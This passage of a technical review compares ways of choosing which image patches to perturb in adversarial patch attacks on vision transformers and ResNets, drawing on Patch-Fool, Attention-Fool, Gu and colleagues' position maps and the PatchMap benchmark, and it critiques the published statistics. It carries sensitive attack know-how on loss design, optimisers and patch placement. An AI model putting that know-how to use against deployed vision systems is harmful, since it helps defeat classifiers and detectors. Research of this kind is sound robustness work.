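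With two patches, gradients were slightly more effective than random choice on all three DeiT models, although the difference on the two smaller ones was one image. With three patches, every rule reduced the accuracy of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S to zero, while DeiT-B classified five images correctly under either random choice or gradients and four under attention. With four patches, DeiT-B classified one image correctly under each rule.

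With four patches, random selection became slightly more effective than gradients against the ResNets, leaving ResNet-50 with 0.60% accuracy rather than 1.04%. This may be because high-gradient patches tend to lie next to each other, so four of them cover less varied parts of the image than four random ones. However, these accuracies correspond to only about 15 and 26 correctly classified images, which is too few to conclude much.

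### How certain is the lead?

A different sample of images would have given slightly different percentages. If two robust accuracies p₁ and p₂ came from independent samples of n images, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For random choice and attention on DeiT-B, the standard error of the difference is 1.20 percentage points, so the gap of 2.64 points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the two rules were equally good, sampling alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 3% of the time.

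| Model | Attention's lead over random | In standard errors | Attention's lead over gradients | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 1.20 points | 2.0 | 2.48 points | 3.9 |
| DeiT-S | 1.16 points | 1.6 | 5.45 points | 6.8 |
| DeiT-B | 2.64 points | 2.2 | 2.55 points | 2.1 |

On the two smaller models, the evidence that attention beats gradients is much stronger than the evidence that attention beats random selection. By the same calculation, gradients have an advantage of between 6 and 7.5 standard errors on the ResNets.

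These samples were not really independent, because the attacks presumably used the same images. Some photographs are hard to attack whichever patch the attacker picks, and they raise both robust accuracies together. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the images on which the two attacks had different outcomes. Let b be the number of images that the model got right only under the random attack, and c the number it got right only under the attention attack. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results, computes

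$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For DeiT-B, b − c is 66. If the two attacks' outcomes were unrelated, b would be about 481 and c about 415, which gives z = 2.2 again. If the attacks mostly failed on the same images, b might be 200 and c 134, and z would rise to 3.6. Fu and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't run the paired test, but it would probably give stronger evidence for the lead.

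Neither calculation accounts for variation between runs. Random selection depends on the draw, and the optimisation may depend on its starting point, but the results include only one figure for each setting. Attention did better on all three DeiT models, which is reassuring, but the models share a training recipe and the experiments use the same images, so the three results are not independent.

Even if attention's lead over random choice is real, an attacker could match it with little extra computation. Against DeiT-B, a random patch failed on 618 images. If the attacker tried each of these again at a new random position and succeeded on just 66, about one in nine, the result would equal that of attention. The second attempts would add about a quarter to the total number of optimisation steps. To match attention on the other models, they would have to succeed on about one in six of the remaining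 images for DeiT-S and about one in four for DeiT-Ti. Fu and colleagues did not try repeated random choices, although their result suggests that these would be hard to beat.

### The choice of layer decides whether attention helps

Fu and colleagues repeated the one-patch attack on DeiT-B with attention scores from each of the 12 layers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
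| Robust accuracy (%) | 21.27 | 23.96 | 23.00 | 22.48 | 21.03 | 21.67 |

| Layer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 27.56 | 28.04 | 27.80 | 28.04 | 28.08 | 27.48 |

Using attention from any of the six early layers gave a stronger attack than choosing patches at random, which left accuracy at 24.76%. All six late layers gave a weaker one. Accuracy rises by almost six points from layer 6 to layer 7, while the late layers differ from each other by no more than 0.6 points. The average over all 12 layers is 25.0%, so picking the layer at random would have worked about as well, on average, as picking the patch at random.

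Fu and colleagues attribute the split to the mixing of information between tokens in later layers. They observed that the attention maps change after layer 6, when more complex relationships between patches appear. This explains why late scores might be uninformative, but an uninformative ranking should do as well as random choice, and these rankings did about three points worse. The late layers seem to direct attention towards patches that are unusually poor targets. Background patches that the model uses to store global information would fit this pattern. Testing this explanation would require checking which patches score highest in the late layers of DeiT-B.

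The two figures for layer 5 differ slightly. The layer comparison gives 21.03%, whereas the comparison of selection rules gives 22.12% for what should be the same attack on the same model. Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference of about 27 images, which could come from random variation between runs or an unreported difference in settings. This 1.1-point gap is more than a third of the size of attention's lead over random choice. It would not be enough to reverse the result for the late layers, which trail random choice by 2.7 to 3.3 points.

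Fu and colleagues chose layer 5 partly because it did best in this comparison. If they used the same test images to choose the layer and to run the main comparison, the DeiT-B result looks slightly better than it should, because the best of 12 noisy scores is usually partly due to chance. The bias cannot be large, since the six early layers average 22.2%, almost exactly the figure in the main comparison. Layer 5 also worked on DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, which is a partial check because no tuning of the layer was published for those models.

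### A loss that attracts attention

Patch-Fool's full attack uses attention a second time, after it has picked the patch. If p is the chosen patch and $s_p^{(l)}$ is the attention it receives in layer l once its pixels have changed, the attacker tries to increase

$$J=J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l}s_p^{(l)}$$

where $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and α is 0.002. The extra term is meant to help the altered patch spread its contents to the other tokens.

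The two aims can conflict, because a change that attracts more attention may also make the true label more likely. When the gradients of the two terms point in opposing directions, Fu and colleagues remove the part of the attention gradient that works against the cross-entropy gradient. Suppose the cross-entropy gradient is (1, 0) and the weighted attention gradient is (−3, 2). Their sum is (−2, 2), and a step in that direction would reduce the cross-entropy loss. After the correction, the attention gradient becomes (0, 2) and the sum is (1, 2), which increases both the loss and the attention.

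On DeiT-B with one patch, the corrected loss lowered robust accuracy to 18.95%, from 22.12% with cross-entropy alone. Adding the attention term to cross-entropy without the correction nearly tripled robust accuracy, to 63.46%, even though the attacker was then maximising attention to the altered patch. With two patches, robust accuracy was 16.11% for the uncorrected sum and 1.32% for cross-entropy alone.

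The size of the attention term helps to explain this failure. DeiT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 197 tokens distribute attention in every head. A patch that captured all of this attention would score 28,368, which multiplying by α reduces to about 57. By comparison, a cross-entropy loss of only 10 means that the model gives the true label a probability of less than 0.005%. The optimiser can therefore increase the objective far more by drawing attention to the patch than by causing an error. Since attracting attention is evidently different from doing damage, there is also reason to be cautious about ranking patches by attention.

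The corrected loss improved the attack by 3.17 points, slightly more than attention-based selection did. The full attack uses both, which makes their effects easy to confuse. Its result (18.95%) is 5.81 points lower than that of random choice under cross-entropy (24.76%), and more than half of that difference comes from the loss. An attacker could apply the same loss to a randomly chosen patch, but Fu and colleagues did not report that combination.

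It is also unclear whether the loss helps on other models. In their main comparison of architectures, Fu and colleagues report that DeiT-S's accuracy under a one-patch attack was 16.31 points below ResNet-50's. If ResNet-50's accuracy was 24.00%, as in their other results, DeiT-S's was about 7.7%, which is higher than the 6.25% from cross-entropy alone. They do not state which loss they used for this comparison, so the higher figure may reflect another difference in settings. Lovisotto and colleagues later used the Patch-Fool loss as a baseline for a different attack on attention.

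### Limits on pixels

Fu and colleagues also tested a milder version of Patch-Fool that limits how much each pixel value can change. A comparison of selection rules would have been most useful here, because the model still classifies more images correctly under these attacks, so a better rule could lower accuracy further. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under these L-infinity limits.

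| Limit per pixel value | DeiT-S, 1 patch | DeiT-S, 4 patches | ResNet-50, 1 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 | 28.33 | 51.16 |
| 16/255 | 60.62 | 7.25 | 43.71 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 | 0.64 | 35.18 |
| 64/255 | 30.77 | 0.00 | 29.17 |
| 128/255 | 14.50 | 0.00 | 24.64 |
| None | 6.25 | 0.00 | 24.00 |

DeiT-S resists small changes better than ResNet-50 and large ones worse. With one patch, the order switches between 64/255 and 128/255. (The figures for DeiT-Ti contain a probable copying error: its two-patch results at 8/255 and 16/255 are identical to those of DeiT-S.)

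By default, Patch-Fool ranks DeiT patches by attention and ResNet patches by gradients, and Fu and colleagues report no alternative rule for these tests. The theoretical argument for gradients is strongest at the 8/255 limit, where DeiT-S still classifies more than a quarter of the images correctly even when four patches are perturbed. Gradients might well beat attention at this limit, reversing the result for unrestricted patches, but we can't tell from this experiment.

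The optimisation may also have been less effective at small limits. Fu and colleagues describe a single schedule of step sizes that starts at 0.2 and shrinks to about 0.06. An 8/255 limit confines each pixel value to a range 0.063 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they kept the same schedule and scale, most steps would have overshot that range, and a better-tuned attack would do more damage.

Patch-Fool also tests an L2 limit, which restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the patches share one allowance. At a limit of 0.5, perturbing four patches instead of one lowered the robust accuracy of DeiT-S only from 67.23% to 53.53%. Under the L-infinity limit of 8/255, where each extra patch has its own allowance, accuracy fell from 66.83% to 28.33%.

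Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, raised the one-patch robust accuracy of DeiT-Ti from 4.01% to as much as 22.48%. The choice of patch could therefore still affect the attack's success on such models, even without pixel limits. Here too, the results cover only Patch-Fool's usual choice by attention.

### Choosing individual pixels

The sparse version of Patch-Fool limits the number of altered pixels and uses optimisation to choose them within the permitted patches. With a limit of 0.5% of the image, the attacker can change about 250 pixels, roughly as many as one patch contains. Confining the changes to one patch left DeiT-S with 7.89% robust accuracy. Spreading them over 16 patches lowered this to 1.44%, but allowing them anywhere in the image raised it to 3.57%.

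The last step is odd, because an attacker who can use the whole image can always use just the 16 patches. The best possible attack on the whole image must therefore be at least as strong, so the higher accuracy reflects a failure of the search. Limiting the candidates to 16 patches evidently helped the optimiser. If Fu and colleagues picked those patches by attention, as they did by default, attention scores may also be useful for narrowing a search rather than making the final choice. Without a comparison against 16 random patches, though, the benefit could come simply from having fewer candidates.

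When the attacker could change only 0.05% of the pixels (about 25), the number of permitted patches hardly mattered. Robust accuracy on DeiT-S stayed between 65.1% and 69.0% whether the attacker could use one patch or all of them.

### Choosing tokens by gradient

*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) had already examined attacks on a few tokens before Patch-Fool. It found that ResNets kept up to about 30 points more accuracy than transformers when the attacker could alter one token. A follow-up by Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, extended the attack to newer models and 10,000 ImageNet images. It ranks patches by the Euclidean norm of the gradient,

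$$E_j=\sqrt{\sum_{p\in P_j}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_p}\right)^2}$$

and then optimises the content of the top few without limiting the size of the changes.

The L2 norm gives more weight to a few very sensitive pixels than does the average absolute gradient, which Fu and colleagues used. A patch whose 768 values all have a gradient of 0.01 has a norm of about 0.28, while a patch with one gradient of 1 and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 1. Their average absolute gradients are in the opposite order, 0.01 and 0.0013. The norm is the right measure for tiny changes under an L2 limit, and the average is right for tiny changes under an L-infinity limit, but neither has that justification when changes are unrestricted.

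With one token, the attack reduced a standard ViT's accuracy from 85.03% to 59.46% and that of the small version of DeiT-III from 81.46% to 21.34%. The most fragile models were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/16 version fell from 66.83% to 1.48%, so a better selection rule could lower it by at most another 1.48 percentage points.

Joshi and colleagues did not compare their gradient rule with attention or random choice. Their figures may understate how much damage a single patch can do to some transformers, because gradients did worse than random choice on the two smaller DeiT models in the Patch-Fool experiment. They also used a shorter optimisation, with at most 100 steps. On ResNet-50, where both studies used gradients to choose one patch, Joshi and colleagues report 38.33% robust accuracy and Fu and colleagues report 24.00%. Part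 of this gap may come from the weights, since the ResNet-50 that Joshi and colleagues used was also more accurate on clean images. With differences this large between studies, selection rules can't be judged by comparing one paper's gradient results with another's attention results.

With a budget of 256 pixels, Joshi and colleagues compared perturbing one full token with perturbing the most sensitive pixels anywhere in the image. Scattered pixels reduced the accuracy of the large version of DeiT-III to 8.58%, compared with 55.27% for the single token. The single token was more effective against two smaller hybrids of transformer and convolutional designs. The smallest fell to 4.03% with one token and 18.35% with scattered pixels.

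### Later experiments on other models

Du, Li and Xu (2024) reran Patch-Fool with randomly chosen patches in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*. They kept the 250 steps and step-size schedule and again used 2,500 ImageNet images. With one patch perturbed, robust accuracy was 4.9% for DeiT-Ti, 6.6% for DeiT-S and 25.4% for DeiT-B. These figures are within 0.9 percentage points of the original random results, so the random baseline seems reliable.

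On DeiT-S, the new random result is also within 0.35 points of the original attention result of 6.25%. The two random results differ by 0.8 points, about 70% of the benefit that Fu and colleagues found from ranking by attention. On DeiT-Ti they differ by 0.3 points, about a quarter of the benefit. On DeiT-B, random choice remains more than three points behind attention. Du and colleagues list the same weight of 0.002 for the attention-based loss, so they may have tested the missing combination of that loss with random patches. If so, the loss gave no visible benefit with random patches. But they also tested models without attention and do not make clear whether they kept the loss for the transformers.

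Selection rules have more room to improve on random choice in some of the new models than in others. Perturbing one random patch left a ViT-S/16 with 0.1% accuracy, so a better choice of patch could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The larger ViT-B/16 kept 12.2%. Swin transformers, which compute attention within local windows, kept 40.3% to 52.6%, and VMamba models, which scan the patches in sequence instead of using attention, kept 50.7% to 59.9%. Swin leaves more room for a good rule, but Patch-Fool's score cannot be applied to it directly, because a patch in a Swin layer can receive attention only from others in its window.

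The optimiser can matter more than the rule for choosing patches on these models. Du and colleagues attacked random patches on the base version of Swin and reduced its accuracy to 43.7%, while Joshi and colleagues chose patches by gradient and reduced it to 73.11%. The two attacks used different numbers of steps and probably different model weights, so these results do not show which rule is better, but the 29-point gap is about 11 times attention's lead on DeiT-B.

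*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from gradients on German traffic signs. The study used Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with a network's internal features to highlight the regions behind a prediction, to place patches of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. Placing patches this way consistently gave higher success rates than placing them randomly or at the centre of the image, including on vision transformers. The patches covered as much area as 4 or 16 ordinary grid patches, and a traffic sign is compact, so a random patch can miss it. The study did not test attention scores.

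None of these later experiments repeated the full comparison of attention, gradients and random choice, so the evidence that attention works best still comes from tests on three DeiT models, with one sample of images and unrestricted pixel changes.

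## Attention-Fool and position tests: how much location matters in a ViT

Ranking patches by attention assumes that the patches receiving the most attention before an attack are the best ones to alter. But altering a patch also changes how much attention it receives, so high attention may result from a successful attack rather than be required for one. Lovisotto and colleagues fixed a patch's location and optimised its content to attract attention. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked every position in the grid. Both groups found that, averaged over many images, location matters far less in ViTs than in ResNets.

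### Why ordinary gradients neglect attention

A patch can affect the output of an attention head in two ways. It can change the information that it supplies (its value vector), or it can change how much the other tokens take from it (the attention weights). If X holds the tokens, A(X) the attention weights and $W_V$ the map that produces the values, the head's output is $A(X)XW_V$. Its gradient has one term for each route, which Lovisotto and colleagues write as

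$$\nabla_X\big[A(X)XW_V\big]=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X+A(X)\,1_X\big]W_V$$

where $1_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first term runs through the weights and the second through the values. Over 100 images, the median ratio of the first to the second was between 0.039 and 0.057 in each of the first nine layers of DeiT-B, so the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. The imbalance was weaker in late layers. The ratio reached 0.192 in layer 11 of DeiT-B and 0.469 in the last layer of ViT-S, a small version of the original ViT.

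The softmax causes the imbalance. If a token receives a share a of one query's attention, that share grows at a rate of a(1 − a) as the token's score rises, which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. Suppose all 197 tokens start with equal scores, so each receives 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 1 increases its share to only 1.4%, while raising it by 5.3 gives it half and raising it by 9.9 gives it 99%. The first small increase in a score therefore does little to raise the cross-entropy, so an attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient mostly changes the values.

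Attention-Fool, the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues designed, avoids the problem by maximising the scores before the softmax. For head h in layer l and an adversarial patch at token p, the attacker increases

$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}B^{hl}_{jp}$$

where $B^{hl}_{jp}$ is the score between token j's query and token p's key, and n is the number of tokens. A smooth version of the maximum combines the heads and layers, so the attack can concentrate on those that respond best. A second version uses only the class token's query. The attacker adds either version to the cross-entropy loss.

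The attention scores need rescaling so that heads with long query and key vectors do not dominate. Without rescaling, the version that uses all queries left DeiT-B with 78.3% robust accuracy, compared with 16.8% for cross-entropy alone. The uncorrected Patch-Fool loss failed similarly.

### Moving one key towards all the queries

We can picture each token's query and key as two points. In the trained models that Lovisotto and colleagues plotted, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key that way raises its score with nearly all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key closer to some queries would take it further from others.

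In a simulation with random tokens, the attacker had to change one token so that its key received at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of queries. The required change shrank as the average token moved further from zero, which separates the cluster of queries from the cluster of keys. It also shrank with more dimensions and with larger weights in the query and key maps, because both amplify small changes.

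Trained models appear to meet these conditions. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the combined query and key map can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 175, compared with 0.80 before training. In the sixth layer, the maximum is still 29.

The patch doesn't need to receive much attention beforehand for this mechanism to work. The clearest demonstration uses DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a convolutional network through a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 64-pixel patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, and ignored any detection that mostly overlapped it. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score where higher is better. On 100 images, DETR with ResNet-101 scored 54.4 without an attack, 31.8 when the attacker used cross-entropy and 2.1 when the attacker added the attention loss. Restoring the clean version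 of the one key that the attack had targeted raised the score to 48.9. Nearly all the damage therefore came through a single key, at a location that had not been chosen for its attention. DETR with ResNet-50 was more robust, scoring 21.0.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that attacking attention scores before the softmax works better than attacking the weights after it. The attacks changed every pixel by at most 8/255 to disrupt DETR's attention. Those that aimed to flatten the attention reduced mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 with a loss on the scores and to 7.96 with a loss on the weights. Those that aimed to reverse its order reduced mAP to 1.28 and 7.45, respectively. These attacks cover the whole image, so they support the explanation of the gradients but provide no evidence about location.

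Jayasundara and colleagues also point out that some newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few sampled points. A single key in these models cannot draw attention from all the queries, so a patch's location may matter more than in a standard ViT.

### Corner against centre

Lovisotto and colleagues tested a 16-pixel patch, aligned with the grid, in the top left corner and at the centre. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and 250 PGD steps, with no limit on the change to each pixel. Some runs added momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. DeiT-B-384 takes larger images, so the same patch covers only one of 576 grid positions.

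| Model | Cross-entropy, corner | Cross-entropy, centre | With momentum, corner | With momentum, centre | Momentum and class-token loss, corner | Momentum and class-token loss, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 49.0 | 31.1 | – | – |
| ViT-B | 13.5 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DeiT-Ti | 19.8 | 23.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B | 36.0 | 44.2 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
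| DeiT-B-384 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 40.6 | 45.9 |

When the attack used momentum, moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 17.9 points, about eight standard errors. The same move raised DeiT-B's accuracy by 4.1 points, or 2.3 standard errors, and lowered ViT-B's by 0.7, which is within chance variation. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is often near the centre, so a central patch often covers part of it. This clearly helped the attack against ResNet-50 but not against DeiT-B.

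On DeiT-B, the gap between the two locations shrank as the attack improved, from 8.2 points with plain cross-entropy to 4.1 with momentum, and with the class-token loss it reversed, to 1.4 points. This suggests better optimisation can make up for a worse location. But on DeiT-B-384, the class-token loss widened the gap from 0.6 to 5.3 points. On DeiT-B, the loss that uses all queries did worse than cross-entropy alone at both locations and left a gap of 9.2 points.

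The optimiser had a larger effect than location in some of these tests. With the patch in the corner, momentum alone lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by 19.2 points, about seven times the advantage of attention-based over random selection in the Patch-Fool experiment.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested only two positions and chose neither by attention. The corner may not be a low-attention position. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of tokens that attract excessive attention, reports that in ViTs such patches often lie near the edges of the image. Without attention scores for both positions on the clean images, the test can't show whether the patch with more attention was the better target.

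A difference between locations would also have been hard to see in ViT-B and DeiT-Ti, because the strongest attacks defeated them almost completely at both. A smaller patch would have been more informative, because an 8-pixel patch in the corner left ViT-B with 50.1% accuracy and DeiT-B with 65.3%. However, Lovisotto and colleagues tested that size only in the corner.

### The Patch-Fool loss at a fixed location

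Lovisotto and colleagues also compared their losses with the one from Patch-Fool, which increases attention weights after the softmax. They placed every patch in the top left corner, so any difference had to come from the content. The Patch-Fool loss left DeiT-B with 52.9% accuracy, ViT-B with 17.5% and DeiT-Ti with 3.2%. On all three, cross-entropy with momentum did more damage without any attention term. (Patch-RS, a random search that needs no gradients, was weaker than the Patch-Fool loss on all six transformers tested.)

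This result fits the argument about small gradients but conflicts with the original experiment, in which Fu and colleagues found that their corrected loss strengthened the attack on DeiT-B.

A change of optimiser may explain part of the conflict. Fu and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts each pixel's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Lovisotto and colleagues used PGD with momentum instead, which uses only the sign of the gradients. Their first step was also smaller, about 0.03 instead of 0.2. A loss tuned for one optimiser can work badly with another, especially when it has to balance two aims.

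Removing the correction for conflicting gradients is another possible cause, since without it the Patch-Fool loss also weakened the original attack on DeiT-B. But Lovisotto and colleagues do not list this among their changes, so the correction was presumably still in place. Their test shows that the Patch-Fool loss performs poorly with this optimiser, but not whether choosing the location by attention would have helped.

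### Attacking every position

Gu and colleagues mapped attack success across all patch positions instead of comparing only two. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, so that differences in training could not explain differences in robustness. They attacked images that both models in a pair classified correctly, replacing one grid patch and optimising its pixels for up to 10,000 steps. Averaged over positions, the attack success rate was 61.5% for DeiT-S and 30.6% for ResNet-50.

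Gu and colleagues published the success rates for ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti at all 196 positions. Averaging them by region gives the following percentages.

| Region | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 39.4 | 60.5 |
| Central 4 by 4 positions | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| Outer edge | 31.7 | 63.8 |
| Ring just inside the edge | 34.4 | 56.6 |
| Four corners | 18.8 | 70.8 |
| Lowest and highest position | 17 and 60 | 45 and 75 |

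ResNet-18 is much more vulnerable to patch attacks at the centre of the image than at the edge, while DeiT-Ti is about equally vulnerable in both places. Gu and colleagues describe the rates on DeiT as similar across positions, which is broadly right.

Each rate probably comes from 100 images, because there were 19,600 attacks in total. If so, chance alone would typically move a position's measured rate about 5 points from its true rate. The standard deviation across positions was 5.7 points for DeiT-Ti and 9.2 for ResNet-18, so much of the variation in the DeiT-Ti map could be noise.

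The corners are an exception. All four had higher rates than the grid average on DeiT-Ti, by a mean of about 10 points, and one had the highest rate in the grid. The corner Lovisotto and colleagues used is therefore a questionable example of a poor location. If the same pattern holds for DeiT-B, they compared two fairly good positions and missed the weaker ones just inside the edge.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the centre was a good target only because the objects were there. They attacked ResNet-18 on images with the main object in a corner and DeiT-Ti on images with it at the centre. ResNet-18 was still most vulnerable at the centre, and attacks on DeiT-Ti still succeeded at similar rates everywhere. The researchers suggest that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's internal units, whereas every patch in a ViT can interact directly with every other patch.

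### What an average over images hides

Location can matter for individual images even when the map is flat. Suppose an attack on one photograph works only at the left of the grid and an attack on another works only at the right. Each position then has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who chooses the position that works for each photograph succeeds every time. Patch-Fool ranks patches separately for each image, so it could in principle benefit from differences that cancel out in the map.

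On DeiT-Ti, about 40% of attacks at an average position failed, so the choice of position could still make a large difference. The published rates do not show how many of those images had a vulnerable patch elsewhere. Finding out would require the results at all 196 positions for each image. Combined with the attention each patch received before the attack, those results would also show whether attacks succeed more often at high-attention positions within the same image. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Lovisotto and colleagues report this comparison.

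The map also comes from attacks with no limit on the change to each pixel. When Gu and colleagues limited the changes to roughly 8/255, one patch fooled DeiT-S on only 4.1% of images and DeiT-Ti on 11.2%. Choosing the location well might help more under that limit, but they published no map for it.

### Shifting a finished patch

Location matters much more once the patch's content is fixed. Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for one position, moved it without optimising it again and measured how often it still fooled the model. The table gives success rates in per cent for shifts along one axis, and shifts along the other gave similar results.

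| Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |

On DeiT-Ti, moving the adversarial patch by a single pixel weakened it far more than moving it by a whole grid patch (16 pixels). The ViT's first step multiplies each pixel value by weights that depend on the pixel's place within its grid patch. After a one-pixel shift, the model multiplies every value by the wrong weights, and one row or column of the pattern falls into the neighbouring grid patch. A 16-pixel shift keeps each value matched with its original weights, so the adversarial patch produces the same token as before, apart from the position embedding.

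However, even a perfectly aligned shift weakens the attack considerably. The moved patch fooled DeiT-Ti on 29% of images, about half the average rate for patches optimised in place. Since the map is nearly flat, the new position is unlikely to be much worse than the old one. The patch's content no longer fits its surroundings, and optimising it again would probably restore most of its success rate.

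Misalignment also weakens an attack much less when the attacker optimises the patch in its misaligned position. Gu and colleagues optimised a patch at a random position, where it could straddle several grid squares. The success rate on DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, whereas shifting a finished patch by one pixel had made it almost useless.

A patch that must work at any position has to be larger. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained patches at random positions to force one particular wrong label. On ViT-B, the success rate was 6.7% for patches 48 pixels wide, 69.6% at 64 pixels and 97.1% at 80 pixels. An 80-pixel patch has 25 times the area of a grid patch and completely covers at least 16 grid squares wherever it lands. Forcing a particular label is harder than causing any error, so an untargeted attack could work with a smaller patch.

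### Attention before and after the attack

Optimising a patch can increase the attention it receives, which attention-based selection rules measure before the attack. Gu and colleagues found that the adversarial patch attracted attention in DeiT's rollout maps. The patch covered 0.51% of the image but accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient saliency in DeiT-S, compared with 0.42% in ResNet-50. When the researchers instead applied noise, blur and other natural corruptions to patches on the main object, DeiT's attention to those patches fell.

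Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured attention to the same image area before and after a patch attack on a robot-control model. On one simulated task, the area initially received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the camera image, compared with the 3.5% it would have received if attention had been spread evenly. A rule based on attention from this word would therefore not have favoured the area. After they added an optimised patch there, its share rose to between 28% and 33%.

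A short calculation shows why a low starting share need not matter much. If an attack raises one key's score for a given query by s and leaves the other scores alone, the key's share of attention changes from a to a′ according to

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'}=e^{s}\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A patch that starts with 0.5% of the attention needs its score to rise by 7.5 to reach 90%, and a patch that starts with 5% needs a rise of 5.1. Starting with ten times the attention therefore reduces the required increase by only 2.4. The benefit may be even smaller for an attacker who can replace all the patch's pixels. In the first layer, a patch's key depends only on its pixels and its position embedding, so replacing the pixels also removes most of what made the key attract attention.

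Higher starting attention could matter more under a tight limit on pixel changes. If the attacker can raise the score by only 2, the first patch goes from 0.5% to 3.6% and the second from 5% to 28%. Ranking by attention might then find noticeably better targets, although such limits also favour ranking by gradients.

More attention does not always give a patch's content more influence, either. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that editing a few neurons in CLIP models moved the unusually long token vectors to chosen patches, and that the class token's attention moved with them. Those patches lost much of their local information, which the researchers used to protect against images in which a written word misleads the model. Moving the long vectors onto the misleading text improved robustness by 43%. An attacker therefore gains from extra attention only if the patch's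 harmful content survives in the token that receives it.

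## Placing a finished patch: how close simple rules come to the best location

An attacker who reuses a ready-made patch only has to decide where to put it. Because the patch's content is fixed, researchers can try thousands of positions on each image and compare the position a rule picks with the best one. On ResNet-50, placing the patch on the main object works somewhat better than placing it at random, but much worse than placing it at the best location. The evidence for vision transformers is weaker and concerns Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method easily confused with self-attention.

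### Trying thousands of positions

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) introduced PatchMap, a benchmark built from ten patches that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues released in *ImageNet-Patch* (2022). Each patch is 50 pixels wide and pushes classifiers towards one label, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". Kimhi and colleagues pasted patches onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel in both directions and recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence at each position. They also tested copies shrunk to 25 and 10 pixels.

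The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports about 150 million tests, covering 2,000 images, two patches, three patch sizes and a 112 by 112 grid of positions. Some positions are too close to the edge of the image for the patch to fit, and a 50-pixel patch fits at only 7,744 of the 12,544.

Skipping every other pixel apparently loses little on ResNet-50, whose first layer moves its filters in steps of two pixels. In a preliminary test on 50 images, Kimhi and colleagues found no difference between this grid and one that used every pixel.

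### Placing the patch on the object

Kimhi and colleagues used the benchmark to motivate a simple rule, segmentation-guided placement. A segmentation network estimates, for every pixel u, the probability b(u) that it belongs to the background. If W is the square that the patch would cover, its score is

$$T(W)=\sum_{u\in W}\big(1-b(u)\big)$$

and the attacker uses the square with the highest score. This requires no gradients from the target model and no queries to it.

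They compared the rule with random placement and with a fixed position, which was the best of four preset offsets from the image centre. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the 50-pixel "Plate" patch, counting only images that each model classified correctly without the patch.

| Model | Random | Fixed | Segmentation-guided | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 7 |
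| ResNet-18 | 57 | 46 | 63 | 6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48 | 41 | 55 | 7 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37 | 35 | 43 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36 | 31 | 39 | 3 |

Segmentation-guided placement performed best on all five models. Kimhi and colleagues report an average gain of 8 points over random placement on the four standard models, but the average calculated from their own figures is 6.5. Their reported average gain of 13 points over fixed placement is correct. The journal version still reports 8 points, although its revised figures for EfficientNet-B1 lower the average to 6.0.

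The 7-point gain on ResNet-50 is also the largest of the six for that model. The other patches and sizes in the comparison gave gains of 2 to 4 points.

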